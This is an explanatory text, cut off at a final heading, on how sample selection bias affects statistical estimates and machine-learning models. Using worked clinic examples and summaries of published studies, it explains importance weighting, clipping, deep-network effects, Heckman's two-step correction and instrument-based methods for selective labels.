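Suppose 2,000 volunteers, half of them frail, take part in a trial of a drug that has no effect on their illness. The illness returns in 60% of frail people and 20% of the others. A lottery assigns 1,000 volunteers to the drug and 1,000 to a placebo, with 500 frail people in each group. The drug has unpleasant side effects, and half of the frail people who take it drop out. The researchers analyse only those who stay.

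In the placebo group, the illness returns in 300 frail people and 100 others, or 40% overall. In the drug group, it returns in 150 of the 250 remaining frail people and 100 of the 500 others, or 33% overall, so the useless drug appears to work. Keeping only people with S = 1 opens the path drug → S ← frailty → illness at the collider, S. If the researchers had instead followed up a random half of all 2,000 volunteers, including those who stopped taking the drug, both groups would have shown about 40%.

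Rohde and Hazlett (2023), in *Revisiting sample selection as a threat to internal validity*, analyse this structure using the example of police records. Officers file a record only if they stop somebody. Whether they make a stop may depend on the race they perceive and on unrecorded features of the encounter that also affect whether they use force. Among recorded stops, perceived race is then associated with those features, so comparing how often officers use force against different groups gives a biased estimate of the effect of perceived race, even among the people stopped. Rohde and Hazlett also show that the average effect of a treatment in a random sample equals, in expectation, the average effect in the population. In a selected sample, it is the average effect for the kind of people who get selected, and an analyst may be unable to estimate even that.

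Choosing at random which patients to annotate (S) gives the clinic the right disease rate among patients with the symptom. It cannot show whether treating the symptom would affect the disease, because nobody assigned the symptom at random, but a model can predict the disease without that information.

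## Reweighting a sample that was not randomised

If the clinic chooses which patients to test by a lottery with known odds, it can weight each tested patient by one over their probability of selection. Most training sets weren't selected by lottery, so these probabilities are unknown. But if the dataset records everything that links selection to the outcome, a developer can estimate the probabilities and weight the examples in the same way.

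### Why weighting restores the population risk

An importance weight is a factor on an example's loss that makes the selected sample stand in for the target population. When selection depends on the input, the weight is

w(x) = P(S = 1) / P(S = 1 | x).

Zadrozny proved that the expected weighted loss in the selected sample then equals the population risk, for any model h and any loss ℓ. The proof has three steps:

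1. The expected weighted loss is the sum, over all x and y, of w(x) × ℓ(h(x), y) × P(x, y | S = 1).
2. The identity for the selected distribution replaces the last factor with P(x, y) × P(S = 1 | x, y) / P(S = 1). After P(S = 1) cancels, the sum is over ℓ(h(x), y) × P(x, y) × P(S = 1 | x, y) / P(S = 1 | x).
3. If S is independent of Y given X, the fraction equals 1. What remains is the sum of ℓ(h(x), y) × P(x, y), which is the population risk.

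The third step requires conditional independence because otherwise the fraction differs from 1 for some outcomes. It also requires positivity, since without it some inputs never occur in the sample and no choice of weights can include their losses in the sum.

In the clinic that tests 50% of patients with the symptom and 10% of the others, the weights are 0.26/0.5 = 0.52 for patients with the symptom and 0.26/0.1 = 2.6 for those without it. The 2,000 tested patients with the symptom count as 1,040 and the 600 without it count as 1,560, which restores the population's 40/60 mix. The correct model's average squared loss falls from 0.213 to its true value of 0.154.

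Zadrozny also checked the theorem on records of donations to a charity. She selected 30% of donors with lower incomes and 90% of those with higher incomes, and repeated the draw 1,000 times. Richer donors gave more, so the unweighted average consistently overestimated the mean donation. The weighted averages centred on the true figure of 15.62, but varied slightly more than the unweighted ones. For a fixed model, the weighted loss is also unbiased. *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Transfer Learning* (2021) adds that the model that minimises this loss is consistent, meaning it approaches the best model as the sample grows.

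The weights can also depend on recorded variables that the model will not have as inputs. In the earlier example, 90% of patients with a family history and 10% of the others were tested, and 70% of the tested patients with the symptom had the disease. Weighting each tested patient by one over their testing rate gives 720/0.9 + 120/0.1 = 2,000 diseased patients out of 4,000, the correct 50%. The proof is the same, with x replaced by the pair of symptom and family history.

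In *Weighted Empirical Risk Minimization*, Vogel, Achab and colleagues (2020) apply the idea to any recorded groups, or strata, as long as the examples within each stratum are representative of it. Each example's weight is its stratum's share of the population divided by that stratum's share of the sample, so a developer who knows the population shares needs no individual records from outside the sample. The strata can be the labels themselves. When the clinic tests 80% of the diseased and 20% of the healthy, 58.4% of those tested are ill. If a survey puts the prevalence at 26%, the weights are 0.26/0.584 ≈ 0.45 for the diseased and 0.74/0.416 ≈ 1.78 for the healthy. These weights correct the odds of disease, which the unequal testing rates had inflated fourfold.

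### Estimating the weights

A developer with a selected sample and unlabelled data from the population can proceed as follows:

1. Estimate each training example's selection probability, or estimate the weights directly.
2. Inspect the weights. They should average about 1, the weighted averages of the inputs should match those in the pool, and no handful of examples should carry most of the total.
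3. Clip the largest weights.
4. Train with each example's loss multiplied by its weight.
5. Train the same model without weights and compare the predictions.

If the weighted and unweighted fits agree, selection has had little effect on this model, and the unweighted fit is usually more precise. If they disagree, the model may be too simple to capture the true relationship, or the weights may be wrong or too noisy.

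When the inputs take only a few values, counting is enough to estimate the probability of selection. The clinic tested 2,000 of 4,000 patients with the symptom and 600 of 6,000 without it, so the estimates are 0.5 and 0.1. Most real inputs never repeat exactly, so Zadrozny suggests training a classifier on the whole pool, with S as the label, to estimate the probability. This requires no outcomes. Cortes, Mohri and colleagues point out in *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory* (2008) that only the selected examples need an estimate, and that the constant P(S = 1) can be left out because it scales every loss equally.

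Sometimes the unlabelled data are a separate sample of the population, such as a survey. The classifier then has to separate selected examples from survey records. If it gives a record with input x the probability g(x) of coming from the survey, the weight is

w(x) = (number selected / number surveyed) × g(x) / (1 − g(x)).

With 2,600 tested patients and a survey of 10,000, g is 4,000/6,000 for people with the symptom, so their weight is 0.26 × 2 = 0.52, as before. An easy mistake is to use one over the probability of "selected" instead, which in this example would make patients without the symptom count 3.7 times as much as those with it, when the right ratio is 5.

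Overfitting can also undo the correction. A classifier that has memorised which examples were selected gives every training example a probability near 1, so the weights are all nearly equal. To avoid this, the developer can estimate each example's probability with a classifier trained on other examples.

Kernel mean matching skips the probabilities altogether. It chooses weights that give the selected sample the same average features as the pool. For m selected inputs xᵢ, n pool inputs x′ⱼ and a list of features Φ(x), it minimises

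‖ (1/m) Σ γᵢ Φ(xᵢ) − (1/n) Σ Φ(x′ⱼ) ‖,

where each weight γᵢ lies between 0 and some maximum and the weights average about 1. If the symptom is the only feature, the solution for the clinic is again 0.52 and 2.6.

Matching a few averages is not always enough, because a group of 50-year-olds has the same average age as a group in which half are 20 and half are 80. A kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are, corresponds to a very long, often infinite list of features. With a suitable kernel, two distributions must be identical if the averages of all these features match. But Cortes and colleagues note that matching these averages produces no weights for held-out examples, so they know of no principled way to tune the method by cross-validation.

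*A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) describes other methods that fit the ratio of the two input distributions as a function of x. All of them become much less accurate when the distributions differ greatly. One remedy is to build a chain of intermediate datasets and estimate the ratio between neighbours. For example, a ratio of 1,000 can be estimated as the product of three ratios of 10, which may be easier than estimating it directly.

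### How errors in the weights reach the model

Estimated weights are never exact. Cortes and colleagues bounded how much an error in the weights can change the trained model's risk, using a property they call distributional stability. A learning algorithm is distributionally stable with constant β if changing the weights by a distance d changes the trained model's loss on any single example by at most βd. The population risk is an average of these losses, so it also changes by at most βd.

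They proved this for a family of methods that includes support vector regression and kernel ridge regression. These methods minimise the weighted loss plus λ times a penalty on complicated models, and β is proportional to 1/λ. A stronger penalty therefore makes the model less sensitive to errors in the weights, but also less able to fit the true relationship.

The remaining question is how large d is. If the true selection probability is p and the estimate is p̂, then

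1/p̂ − 1/p = (p − p̂) / (p p̂),

so small probabilities magnify errors. Estimating 0.50 as 0.49 changes a weight from 2 to 2.04, while estimating 0.03 as 0.02 changes it from 33 to 50. For probabilities estimated by counting, the result is that the two models' risks differ, with probability at least 1 − δ, by at most a constant times

(B²/λ) × √( log(2m′/δ) / (p₀n) ).

Here B is the largest value of 1/p or 1/p̂ in the sample, m′ is the number of distinct inputs in the sample, n is the size of the pool and p₀ is the frequency of the rarest input. The product p₀n is roughly the number of times the rarest input occurs in the pool. If B doubles, the bound quadruples, and the pool would have to be 16 times as large to offset the increase.

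The corresponding bound for kernel mean matching contains √(B²/m + 1/n), where B is now the largest allowed weight. More unlabelled data shrinks only the second term, so beyond some point only more labelled examples help. With a large enough pool, the bound for counting is better.

Cortes and colleagues tested both methods on nine regression datasets. They simulated selection that depended on a random combination of the inputs, and trained support vector regression models with four sets of weights. For the counting method, they grouped similar examples with a decision tree and counted within each group. The table shows the mean squared error divided by the variance of the outcome.

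| Dataset | No weights | True probabilities | Counting in groups | Kernel mean matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 0.654 | 0.551 | 0.623 | 0.709 |
| Bank32nh | 0.903 | 0.610 | 0.635 | 0.691 |
| Bank8fm | 0.085 | 0.058 | 0.068 | 0.079 |
| Cal-housing | 0.395 | 0.360 | 0.375 | 0.595 |
| Cpu-act | 0.673 | 0.523 | 0.568 | 0.518 |
| Cpu-small | 0.682 | 0.477 | 0.408 | 0.531 |
| Housing | 0.509 | 0.390 | 0.482 | 0.469 |
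| Kin8nm | 0.594 | 0.523 | 0.574 | 0.704 |
| Puma8nh | 0.685 | 0.674 | 0.641 | 0.903 |

Counting in groups gave better results than no weighting on all nine datasets, and kernel mean matching did so on five. The results of kernel mean matching also varied much more between runs, with standard deviations of 0.24 and 0.28 on the two Cpu datasets.

These figures make weighting look more useful than it generally is. For each dataset, Cortes and colleagues tried ten selection rules and reported the one where weighting with the true probabilities helped most. They disclose this, and chose that rule because they wanted cases with something to correct. The experiment is therefore good evidence about which estimation method works better, but weak evidence about how often weighting will help a developer at all.

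### The price in variance

Even perfect weights make a sample less informative, because a few heavily weighted examples can dominate the result. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is the number of equally weighted examples that would be roughly as informative. In the clinic that tests 50% and 10%, the effective sample size is 2,600²/4,597, or about 1,471, so the 2,600 tests are about as informative as 1,471 random ones for estimating an average over all patients.

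The loss can be far worse. In the earlier straight-line example, let the selection probability be exactly x, for x spread evenly between 0 and 1. Then P(S = 1) = 1/2, the weight is 1/(2x), and the density of the selected inputs is 2x. The average weight is 1, as it should be. The average squared weight is

∫ (1/(4x²)) × 2x dx = ∫ 1/(2x) dx,

which is infinite when the integral starts at 0. The weighted fit still converges to the population's best line, but slowly and erratically. In a sample of 10,000, the largest weight is typically about 60, and in a sample of a million it is about 600. The effective sample size keeps falling as a share of the actual one, and this is a warning that a developer can see in the data.

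Clipping raises every selection probability below a floor c to c. The weight becomes 1/(2 max(x, c)), and the average squared weight becomes 1/4 + ½ ln(1/c), which is finite. But inputs below c then count for too little, so the fitted line is slightly wrong. The table shows both effects.

| Floor, c | Largest weight | Effective share of the sample | Error if the truth is the curve x² | Noise cost if the truth is a line |
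|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | Falls towards 0 | 0.0056 | No limit |
| 0.001 | 500 | 27% | 0.0056 | 11.9 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 39% | 0.0056 | 7.5 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 64% | 0.0058 | 4.1 |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 85% | 0.0072 | 3.2 |
| 1 (equal weights) | 0.5 | 100% | 0.0100 | 3.0 |

The fourth column is the squared error in the population with unlimited data. The last column gives the expected squared error of the fitted line in large samples, as a multiple of σ²/n, assuming the truth is a straight line plus noise with variance σ². A floor of 0.1 removes about 94% of the selection error and keeps the largest weight at 5. Lowering the floor further removes little more of that error and makes the fit much noisier.

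Setting a minimum probability for selecting each example is better than setting a floor on the weights. If the people collecting the data had selected every example with a probability of at least 0.1, the sample would have been 1% larger. With exact weights, its effective share would have been 60%, and the fitted line would have converged to the right one.

Kimura and Hino describe two smoother alternatives to clipping. One raises each weight to a power between 0 and 1. The other uses "relative" weights, which compare the population with a mixture of the population and the sample and so cannot exceed a chosen limit. In the straight-line example, taking the square root of the weights gives an effective share of 89% and an error of 0.0068, both slightly better than with a floor of 0.3.

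A high effective sample size does not prove that the data are adequate. If the clinic never tested anyone without the symptom, all its weights would be equal and the effective share would be 100%, even though the sample would include none of the 60% of patients who lack the symptom. The developer also has to check the pool for members that are unlike any selected example.

### When weighting is worth it

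Under input-dependent selection, a model that can represent the truth does not need weights, and using them adds noise, as the last column of the table shows. With a floor of 0.01, weighting raises the noise from 3.0 to 7.5, which is equivalent to throwing away 60% of the sample.

If the true relationship is the curve, weighting removes an error of 0.0044 that more data would never remove. Whether weighting improves accuracy overall depends on the noise and the sample size. When the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the weighted line (floor 0.01) is more accurate than the unweighted one only above roughly 1,000 examples.

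Weighting does not change what some models learn. A model that estimates the share of diseased patients separately for each symptom group gives the same answer with and without weights, because everyone in a group has the same weight. Weighting matters when examples with different weights share parameters, or when the weights depend on something that is not an input.

Vogel and colleagues tested how large the gain is on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. They divided its 1,000 classes into 33 strata, removed training images so that some strata became rare, and then trained two classifiers on features from an existing neural network.

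| Classifier | Error without weights | Error with stratum weights | Error on the full, unbiased data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 34.4% | 32.9% | 29.7% |
| One hidden layer | 37.1% | 36.4% | 31.6% |

Weighting recovered about a third of the loss for the linear model and an eighth for the more flexible one. Part of the remaining gap comes from the smaller training set, which weighting cannot fix. The bound Vogel and colleagues prove grows in proportion to the largest weight, so it becomes useless when a stratum is almost absent from the sample.

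*Feature-Weighted Maximum Representative Subsampling* (Hauptmann and Kramer, 2026) reports that kernel mean matching did worse than no weighting on seven of eight tabular datasets. Weights from estimated selection probabilities also did worse than no weighting on seven, and tied with it on the eighth. Most of the differences were small, and Hauptmann and Kramer suspect that extreme weights caused the worse results.

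Their design offers a further explanation. They created the bias by discarding 90% of the positive examples, so selection depended on the outcome, and weights based on the inputs could not have been correct. They also scored the models by how well they ranked positive examples above negative ones. Selection on the outcome alone leaves the true ranking intact, so the weights had little to correct and could only add noise. The study shows how weighting can do harm when the diagram is wrong, but it is not evidence against weighting when selection depends on the inputs.

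Some of the variance is avoidable. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) proves that weights based on a summary of the inputs can give a lower risk in large samples than weights based on all of them, if the summary keeps everything relevant to the outcome. Suppose equal numbers of patients with the symptom live near the clinic and far from it, and the clinic tests 90% of those nearby and 10% of those far away. Suppose also that distance has nothing to do with the disease. Weights that include distance reduce the effective sample size to 36% of the patients tested in this group. Weights that ignore distance keep it at 100% and cause no bias, but someone has to know, or learn from the labelled data, that distance is irrelevant.

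The best degree of correction depends on the problem. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) lists factors including the size of the shift, the accuracy of the weights, the noise and how far the model is from the truth. Developers usually pick one exponent for the weights by a criterion such as weighted cross-validation. The paper instead proposes averaging models trained with different degrees of weighting, so that the prediction does not depend on one uncertain choice.

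### Deep networks

Large neural networks raise a problem that the theorem does not cover. A network with enough parameters can fit every training label, and once every training loss is close to zero, weighting the losses hardly changes their total. Many different networks then have almost the same weighted loss.

In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2019) trained a convolutional network to tell 5,000 photographs of cats from 5,000 of dogs, with weights on the two classes ranging from 1:256 to 256:1. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. The effect faded as training went on, and after 1,000 passes through the data the weights had no clear relation to that number. Mislabelling 5% of the training images made little difference, because the network could fit the wrong labels too.

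They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned the language model BERT to recognise paraphrases. But with the most extreme weights, the predictions took more than 100 passes through the training data to settle. Developers usually fine-tune BERT for only three or four passes, so they would still see the effect of the weights.

Byrd and Lipton also removed some of the cats or dogs from the training set and tried to compensate with weights. Removing the images clearly shifted the model's predictions, but the weights failed to balance them. Byrd and Lipton suggested subsampling instead, which means discarding examples of the overrepresented kind until the mix is right. In the clinic, this would mean keeping all 600 tested patients without the symptom and a random 400 of the 2,000 with it. That leaves 1,000 examples, fewer than the effective sample size of 1,471 under weighting.

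Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explained why the effect fades. The usual classification losses fall roughly as e^(−z), where z is the margin by which the model gets an example right. Once a model separates the classes, scaling up its parameters always lowers the loss further, so training never reaches a finite optimum.

In an example with two training points, one class sits at +1 with weight 256 and the other at −1 with weight 1. For a model of steepness k trained with an exponential loss, the best boundary lies at −ln(256)/(2k), or about −2.8/k. At k = 5 the boundary is at −0.55, more than halfway from the middle to the lighter class. At k = 50 it is at −0.055, almost back in the middle. Steepness grows only with the logarithm of training time, so the weights can affect the boundary for a long time before their effect fades.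 When the model cannot separate the data, there is a finite optimum, and the weights permanently affect where it lies.

Xu and colleagues also bound the error of such networks in the target population. Their bound multiplies the network's complexity term by a measure of the distance between the two input distributions. With exact weights, this amounts to replacing the sample size n with the effective sample size, so the variance problem remains in deep networks even when the weights do not affect the final boundary.

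#### Regularisation, early stopping and the choice of loss

The two-point case also explains which remedies work. An L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, and early stopping both keep k from growing. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, the L2 penalty restored part of the weights' effect. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, does not limit the size of the parameters and did not restore the effect.

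Byrd and Lipton were right to be uneasy about this solution. In the two-point case, the same weight of 256 puts the boundary at −0.55 if the penalty holds k at 5 and at −0.28 if it holds k at 10. The strength of the penalty therefore determines how much correction the weights provide, even though it is unrelated to how the data were selected.

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022) showed in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* that the weights lose their effect because of the loss's exponential tail. They instead used a loss that falls more slowly, such as 1/z for large margins. With that loss, the best boundary in the two-point case is at −0.88 whatever the steepness, so further training does not erase the weights' effect.

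They tested the loss on images of 5,000 cats and 500 dogs, a fifth of which they set aside for validation, and on portraits in which hair colour was associated with gender. Every network fitted its training data perfectly. With weights, the new loss gave higher test accuracy than the usual loss on both datasets, by up to 9%. With early stopping, the usual loss also improved, and the new loss was significantly better only on the cats and dogs. Subsampling with the usual loss was also highly competitive.

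Their theory implies that, in the case they analysed, a class underrepresented by a factor of τ should receive a weight of about τ³, or 1,000 for a factor of 10. Larger powers of the weights also improved accuracy in their experiments. For a network that fits all its training data, the weight P(S = 1)/P(S = 1 | x) is therefore a starting point for tuning. The weighting theorem shows that this weight is exactly right for the average loss, but it does not cover the boundary the network learns.

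#### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (Vo, 2025) repeated the cats-and-dogs experiment with weights from 1:128 to 128:1. The networks converged to similar predictions after about 230 passes through the training data. An L2 penalty again restored part of the weights' effect, but dropout did not. When one class was rarer in the training set, the weights did not correct the imbalance, with or without the penalty.

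Vo also tried selection within classes, which is closer to input-dependent selection. The network had to tell animals (cats and dogs) from vehicles (cars and trucks), and the proportions of cats to dogs and of cars to trucks differed between training and testing. All versions scored about 50.3%, including one trained without a shift. That is close to guessing on a task that networks normally do well, so the experiment is not evidence for or against weighting.

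The larger gap is in the theory of input-dependent selection for flexible models that cannot represent the true function. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) found that earlier work had mostly assumed the model class contained the true function, and that systematic studies of misspecified overparameterised models were missing. The 2026 proof about weighting in a latent space allows misspecification, but it covers a fixed summary of the inputs and a predictor with a fixed, finite number of parameters. The experiments with cats and dogs used class weights, so they do not settle what happens when selection depends on the input and the network fits every label.

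## When selection depends on something nobody recorded

Importance weights correct only for causes of selection that are recorded in the data. In the example of the doctors' unwritten suspicion, the clinic tests 40% of the patients in each symptom group. Every weight is therefore 0.4/0.4 = 1, and the model still outputs 0.65 and 0.14 instead of 0.5 and 0.1. Weights based on the suspicion would work, but nobody can assign them without knowing whom the doctors suspected.

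Adding a model's predicted labels for the whole pool does not remove the bias either. In one experiment in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), homes above a price cutoff were 2, 5 or 10 times as likely as other homes to be labelled with their price. Every estimator was biased, whether it used the labelled homes alone or combined them with a model's predictions. The bias generally grew as the difference in labelling rates increased.

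More than one population could have produced the same selected data, so any correction needs an assumption or outside information. A developer can model how the selection works, use differences between the people who made the selection, or accept a range of possible answers.

### Heckman's two equations

Economists encountered this problem in wage data. A researcher sees wages only for people who work, and some people may stay at home because of low wage offers that their recorded education and experience do not explain. *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error* (Heckman, 1979) treats the resulting bias like the bias from leaving a relevant variable out of a regression. Under the paper's assumptions, an analyst can estimate the missing variable and add it to the regression.

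The model has one equation for selection and one for the outcome:

- S = 1 if γᵀw + u > 0, and S = 0 otherwise;
- Y = f(x) + ε, which the researcher sees only if S = 1.

Here w contains the recorded variables that affect selection, and γ contains their coefficients. The error u stands for unrecorded influences on selection, and ε for unrecorded influences on the outcome. The two errors are jointly normal with correlation ρ, and their standard deviations are 1 for u and σ for ε. If doctors tend to test patients who are sicker than their records suggest, ρ is positive. If ρ is zero, selection depends only on what the data contain, and weighting is enough.

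Write c for γᵀw. The bias then follows in three steps:

1. Because the errors are jointly normal, ε equals ρσu plus noise that is unrelated to u.
2. A selected example must have u > −c. The average of a standard normal variable above −c is φ(c)/Φ(c), where φ is the normal density and Φ is the probability of a value below c.
3. The average outcome among selected examples is therefore f(x) + ρσλ(c), with λ(c) = φ(c)/Φ(c).

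Statisticians call λ the inverse Mills ratio. It is about 0.2 for an example with a 90% chance of selection, 0.8 at 50% and 1.8 at 10%. An example selected despite a low chance probably had an unusually high u, so its outcome is further from what x alone would predict.

Heckman's two-step method fits two regressions. The first is a probit regression on all examples, which models the selection probability as Φ(γᵀw) and gives an estimate of λ for each example. The second regresses Y on x and λ using only the selected examples, and the coefficient of λ estimates ρσ. To predict outcomes in the population, the analyst uses f(x) without the λ term. If both equations are correct, a coefficient of λ close to zero suggests that unrecorded causes of selection matter little.

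The probit regression requires w for the unselected examples too, so the method does not work on a dataset that has no record of them. Analysts can also fit both equations at once by maximum likelihood, which gives more precise estimates if the assumptions hold. For a yes-or-no outcome like the clinic's, the outcome equation becomes a second threshold rule.

### Why the correction needs an instrument

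If selection depends only on x and u, λ is a function of x. A flexible f can then absorb any multiple of λ, so an analyst cannot separate the true relationship from the bias using the data. With a linear f, the analyst can in principle use the curvature of λ to tell them apart, but λ is not very curved. It falls from 1.53 to 0.80 to 0.29 as c goes from −1 to 0 to 1. The correction then depends heavily on the errors being exactly normal.

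An instrument is a variable that affects selection but has no other connection with the outcome. Suppose the clinic's test gives a severity score, and the laboratory can process many more samples on quiet days than on busy ones. Half of the patients with the symptom come on quiet days and half on busy days. The true average score for all these patients is 50 and ρσ is 5, but the analyst knows neither number.

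| | Quiet day | Busy day |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a test | 90% | 10% |
| λ | 0.195 | 1.755 |
| Average score among the tested | 51.0 | 58.8 |

Severity is unrelated to the day of the visit, so the whole 7.8-point difference must come from selection. Dividing it by the difference in λ, 1.56, gives ρσ = 5. Subtracting 5 × 0.195 from 51.0 then gives the true average, 50.

Weighting makes the estimate worse here. Most of the tested patients came on quiet days, so the unweighted average is 51.8, fairly close to the truth. Weighting each patient by one over the chance of a test gives quiet and busy days equal influence and raises the average to 54.9. It rises because the few patients tested on busy days are the most strongly selected and receive the largest weights.

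An analyst can check from the data that the day affects testing, but has to use outside knowledge to argue that the day is otherwise unrelated to severity. If an epidemic fills the laboratory and also makes patients sicker, the day is not a valid instrument, and the corrected average will be wrong.

### A neural version

Howe (2026), in *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty*, replaced f with a neural network and kept a linear selection equation. In the main simulation, the outcome was a wavy function of x plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. About half of the 2,000 examples in the pool were selected, and examples with high x were less likely to be chosen. Howe trained groups of five networks and checked their 90% prediction intervals, which should contain 90% of new outcomes. The table gives results for inputs with a selection probability of at most 30%, with an instrument and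 an error correlation of 0.9.

| Method | Outcomes inside the 90% intervals | Bias of the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ensemble | 64.4% | 0.441 |
| Ensemble with exact importance weights | 43.1% | 0.678 |
| Two-step correction | 88.9% | 0.002 |

Disagreement within an ensemble, which developers often treat as a sign of uncertainty, does not reveal the bias here because all five networks learn the same biased average. The exact weights did harm for the same reason as in the severity example. When Howe fixed ρ at zero but kept the rest of the corrected network, its intervals covered only 69.3%, so the improvement came from modelling the correlated errors.

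Without an instrument, the two-step correction had a bias of 0.778, and its intervals covered 40.3% of outcomes. Fitting both equations jointly gave a bias of 0.582 and coverage of 84.7%. Coverage was close to the right level only because the networks' predictions differed so much that their intervals became very wide. Good coverage alone therefore doesn't show that a correction has worked.

The joint fit also needed a training schedule, because otherwise the flexible outcome network absorbed the selection effect and the estimated correlation fell towards zero. Howe prevented this by holding ρ at zero for the first 100 of 1,500 passes through the data, but recommends the two-step version as the default because it needs no such schedule.

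Howe also tried the method on wine ratings and Californian house prices, with simulated selection, an artificial instrument and an error correlation of 0.8. The figures below are calibration errors in regions where selection was rare, and lower is better.

| Method | House prices | Wine ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ensemble | 0.201 | 0.223 |
| Ensemble with exact importance weights | 0.235 | 0.252 |
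| Two-step correction | 0.051 | 0.138 |
| Ensemble trained on the complete data | 0.026 | 0.049 |

These results are more convincing than the simulation, where the errors were normal, as the correction assumes. Real prices and ratings fit the model less closely, and the correction still helped. But Howe built the instrument into the selection rule, so the experiments do not show how often a developer will find a good instrument.

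One of Howe's own examples, published tables of benchmark results, has none. These tables are selected samples because researchers choose which benchmarks to report for a new model. Howe fitted the two equations to tables from the website Papers with Code. In 8 of the 13 fits, the estimated error correlation was exactly 1 or −1, a common sign that the data do not determine it.

Howe suggests that machine learning projects look for instruments in the sensor, site, annotator or batch that an example came from, or in deliberate randomness in how a system collects data. Deliberate randomness is the safest of these. A hospital site may affect which scans enter a dataset, but it is not a valid instrument if different sites serve patients with different levels of risk.

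### Selective labels and different decision-makers

The selective labels problem arises when somebody's decision determines whether anyone learns the outcome, as with bail, loans and medical tests. *Inference on High Dimensional Selective Labeling Models* (2024) treats it as an endogenous sample selection problem of the kind Heckman studied, with a yes-or-no outcome.

Some judges, doctors and loan officers are more lenient than others, and offices often assign cases to them by lottery or rota, so the assignment can serve as the instrument. In *Leniency Designs*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár (2025) explain how economists use such assignments to estimate the effects of decisions, such as that of a patent on a firm's later inventions. The assignments matter for selective labels because a defendant detained by a strict judge might have been released by a lenient one, and the court would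 then have learned the outcome.

Chen and colleagues set out what the assignment must satisfy:

- **Relevance.** Decision-makers differ in how often they select cases with the same recorded inputs.
- **Independence.** Among cases with the same recorded inputs, the assignment is unrelated to the outcome and to its unrecorded causes.
- **Exclusion.** The decision-maker affects the recorded label only by deciding whether anyone will see it.

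The last condition holds well for a medical test that only reveals an existing disease, but it may not hold when a loan officer also sets the interest rate, because a higher rate can itself cause a default.

#### Two doctors

Suppose the clinic has a lenient doctor and a strict one, and the receptionist assigns patients to them at random. The lenient doctor tests 80% of the patients under suspicion and 40% of the others. The strict doctor tests 40% and none. Among patients with the symptom, the results are:

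| Doctor | Patients | Tested | Tested, with disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 2,000 | 1,200 | 720 |
| Strict | 2,000 | 400 | 320 |

Of the 1,600 tested patients, 1,040 have the disease, which is the same 65% as before. But the lenient doctor carries out 800 more tests than the strict one and finds 400 more cases, so the disease rate among the additional tests is 50%, the true share. For patients without the symptom, the lenient doctor carries out 1,200 more tests and finds 120 more cases, which gives the correct 10%.

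With Z for the assigned decision-maker, coded as a number, the general formula is

P(Y = 1 | x) = Cov(SY, Z | x) / Cov(S, Z | x).

The product SY is 1 for a selected example with Y = 1 and 0 for every other example, so it is known even for untested patients.

The formula works here because the lenient doctor's testing rate is 40 points higher for both suspected and unsuspected patients, so the additional patients are a fair sample of everyone with the symptom. Suppose instead that the lenient doctor tests 90% of suspected patients and 30% of the others, while the strict doctor tests 30% and 10%. The lenient doctor finds 780 cases in 1,200 tests, and the strict one finds 260 in 400. The 800 additional tests find 520 more cases, so the formula gives 65%, as wrong as before. The disease rate among tested patients is also the same for both doctors, so an analyst might conclude that the doctors'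 choices caused no bias.

Chen and colleagues prove that the formula is right exactly when, among cases with the same recorded inputs, the decision-maker's effect on selection is uncorrelated with the risk of the outcome. The condition holds, for example, if every decision-maker uses the unrecorded information in the same additive way, like the first pair of doctors, or if the unrecorded causes of selection are independent of the unrecorded causes of the outcome. Chen and colleagues consider the condition too strong for many real settings, even when the assignment is perfectly random.

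Economists often make a different assumption, monotonicity, that a lenient decision-maker selects everyone a strict one would, and some others. The formula then gives the outcome rate among people whose selection depends on who decides. That rate may differ from the rate among all patients, as it does for the second pair of doctors. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, also consider monotonicity particularly unlikely for human decision-makers. For example, one doctor may be quick to test older patients and slow to test younger ones, while a colleague does the reverse.

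#### Many decision-makers with few cases each

An analyst has to estimate each decision-maker's leniency from the cases they handled. If a doctor saw only five patients, the decision to test each patient has a large effect on the estimate. That decision also depends on the doctor's unrecorded suspicion, so the estimate reintroduces some of the bias that the instrument should remove.

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues give a rule of thumb for the size of the remaining bias. When errors have constant variance and the instrument explains little of the variation in decisions, it is roughly the original bias divided by the expected F statistic, which measures how strongly the decision-makers' identities predict selection. If the expected F statistic is 4, about a quarter of the bias remains. To correct for this, they estimate leniency for each case from all the other cases.

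They also stress that assignment is rarely completely random. The US Patent Office sorts applications by technology and then assigns them to an examiner in a specialist group. Comparing examiners across groups would confuse differences in leniency with differences between technologies, so researchers have to compare examiners who could have received the same application.

#### Cases that nobody selects

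Comparing decision-makers cannot reveal the outcomes of cases that all of them reject. *Beyond survivorship bias* (Dunn and Beltran, 2026) describes this problem in drug discovery. Chemists discard some compounds early because of safety concerns, so the models that later predict toxicity learn only from the compounds that went on to testing. Generative AI can now propose molecules similar to the discarded ones. If a safety rule blocked all testing of a certain kind of compound, reweighting the data cannot recover the missing results. Dunn and Beltran also warn against assuming that the discarded compounds were toxic, since chemists may have abandoned them for other reasons or because of rules that are now outdated.

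*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) uses experts' judgment to fill in missing labels where the experts decide consistently. This is reasonable if their agreement reflects knowledge. But if doctors all share the same mistaken belief about who cannot have a disease, the model will learn that mistake.

### Ranges instead of single answers

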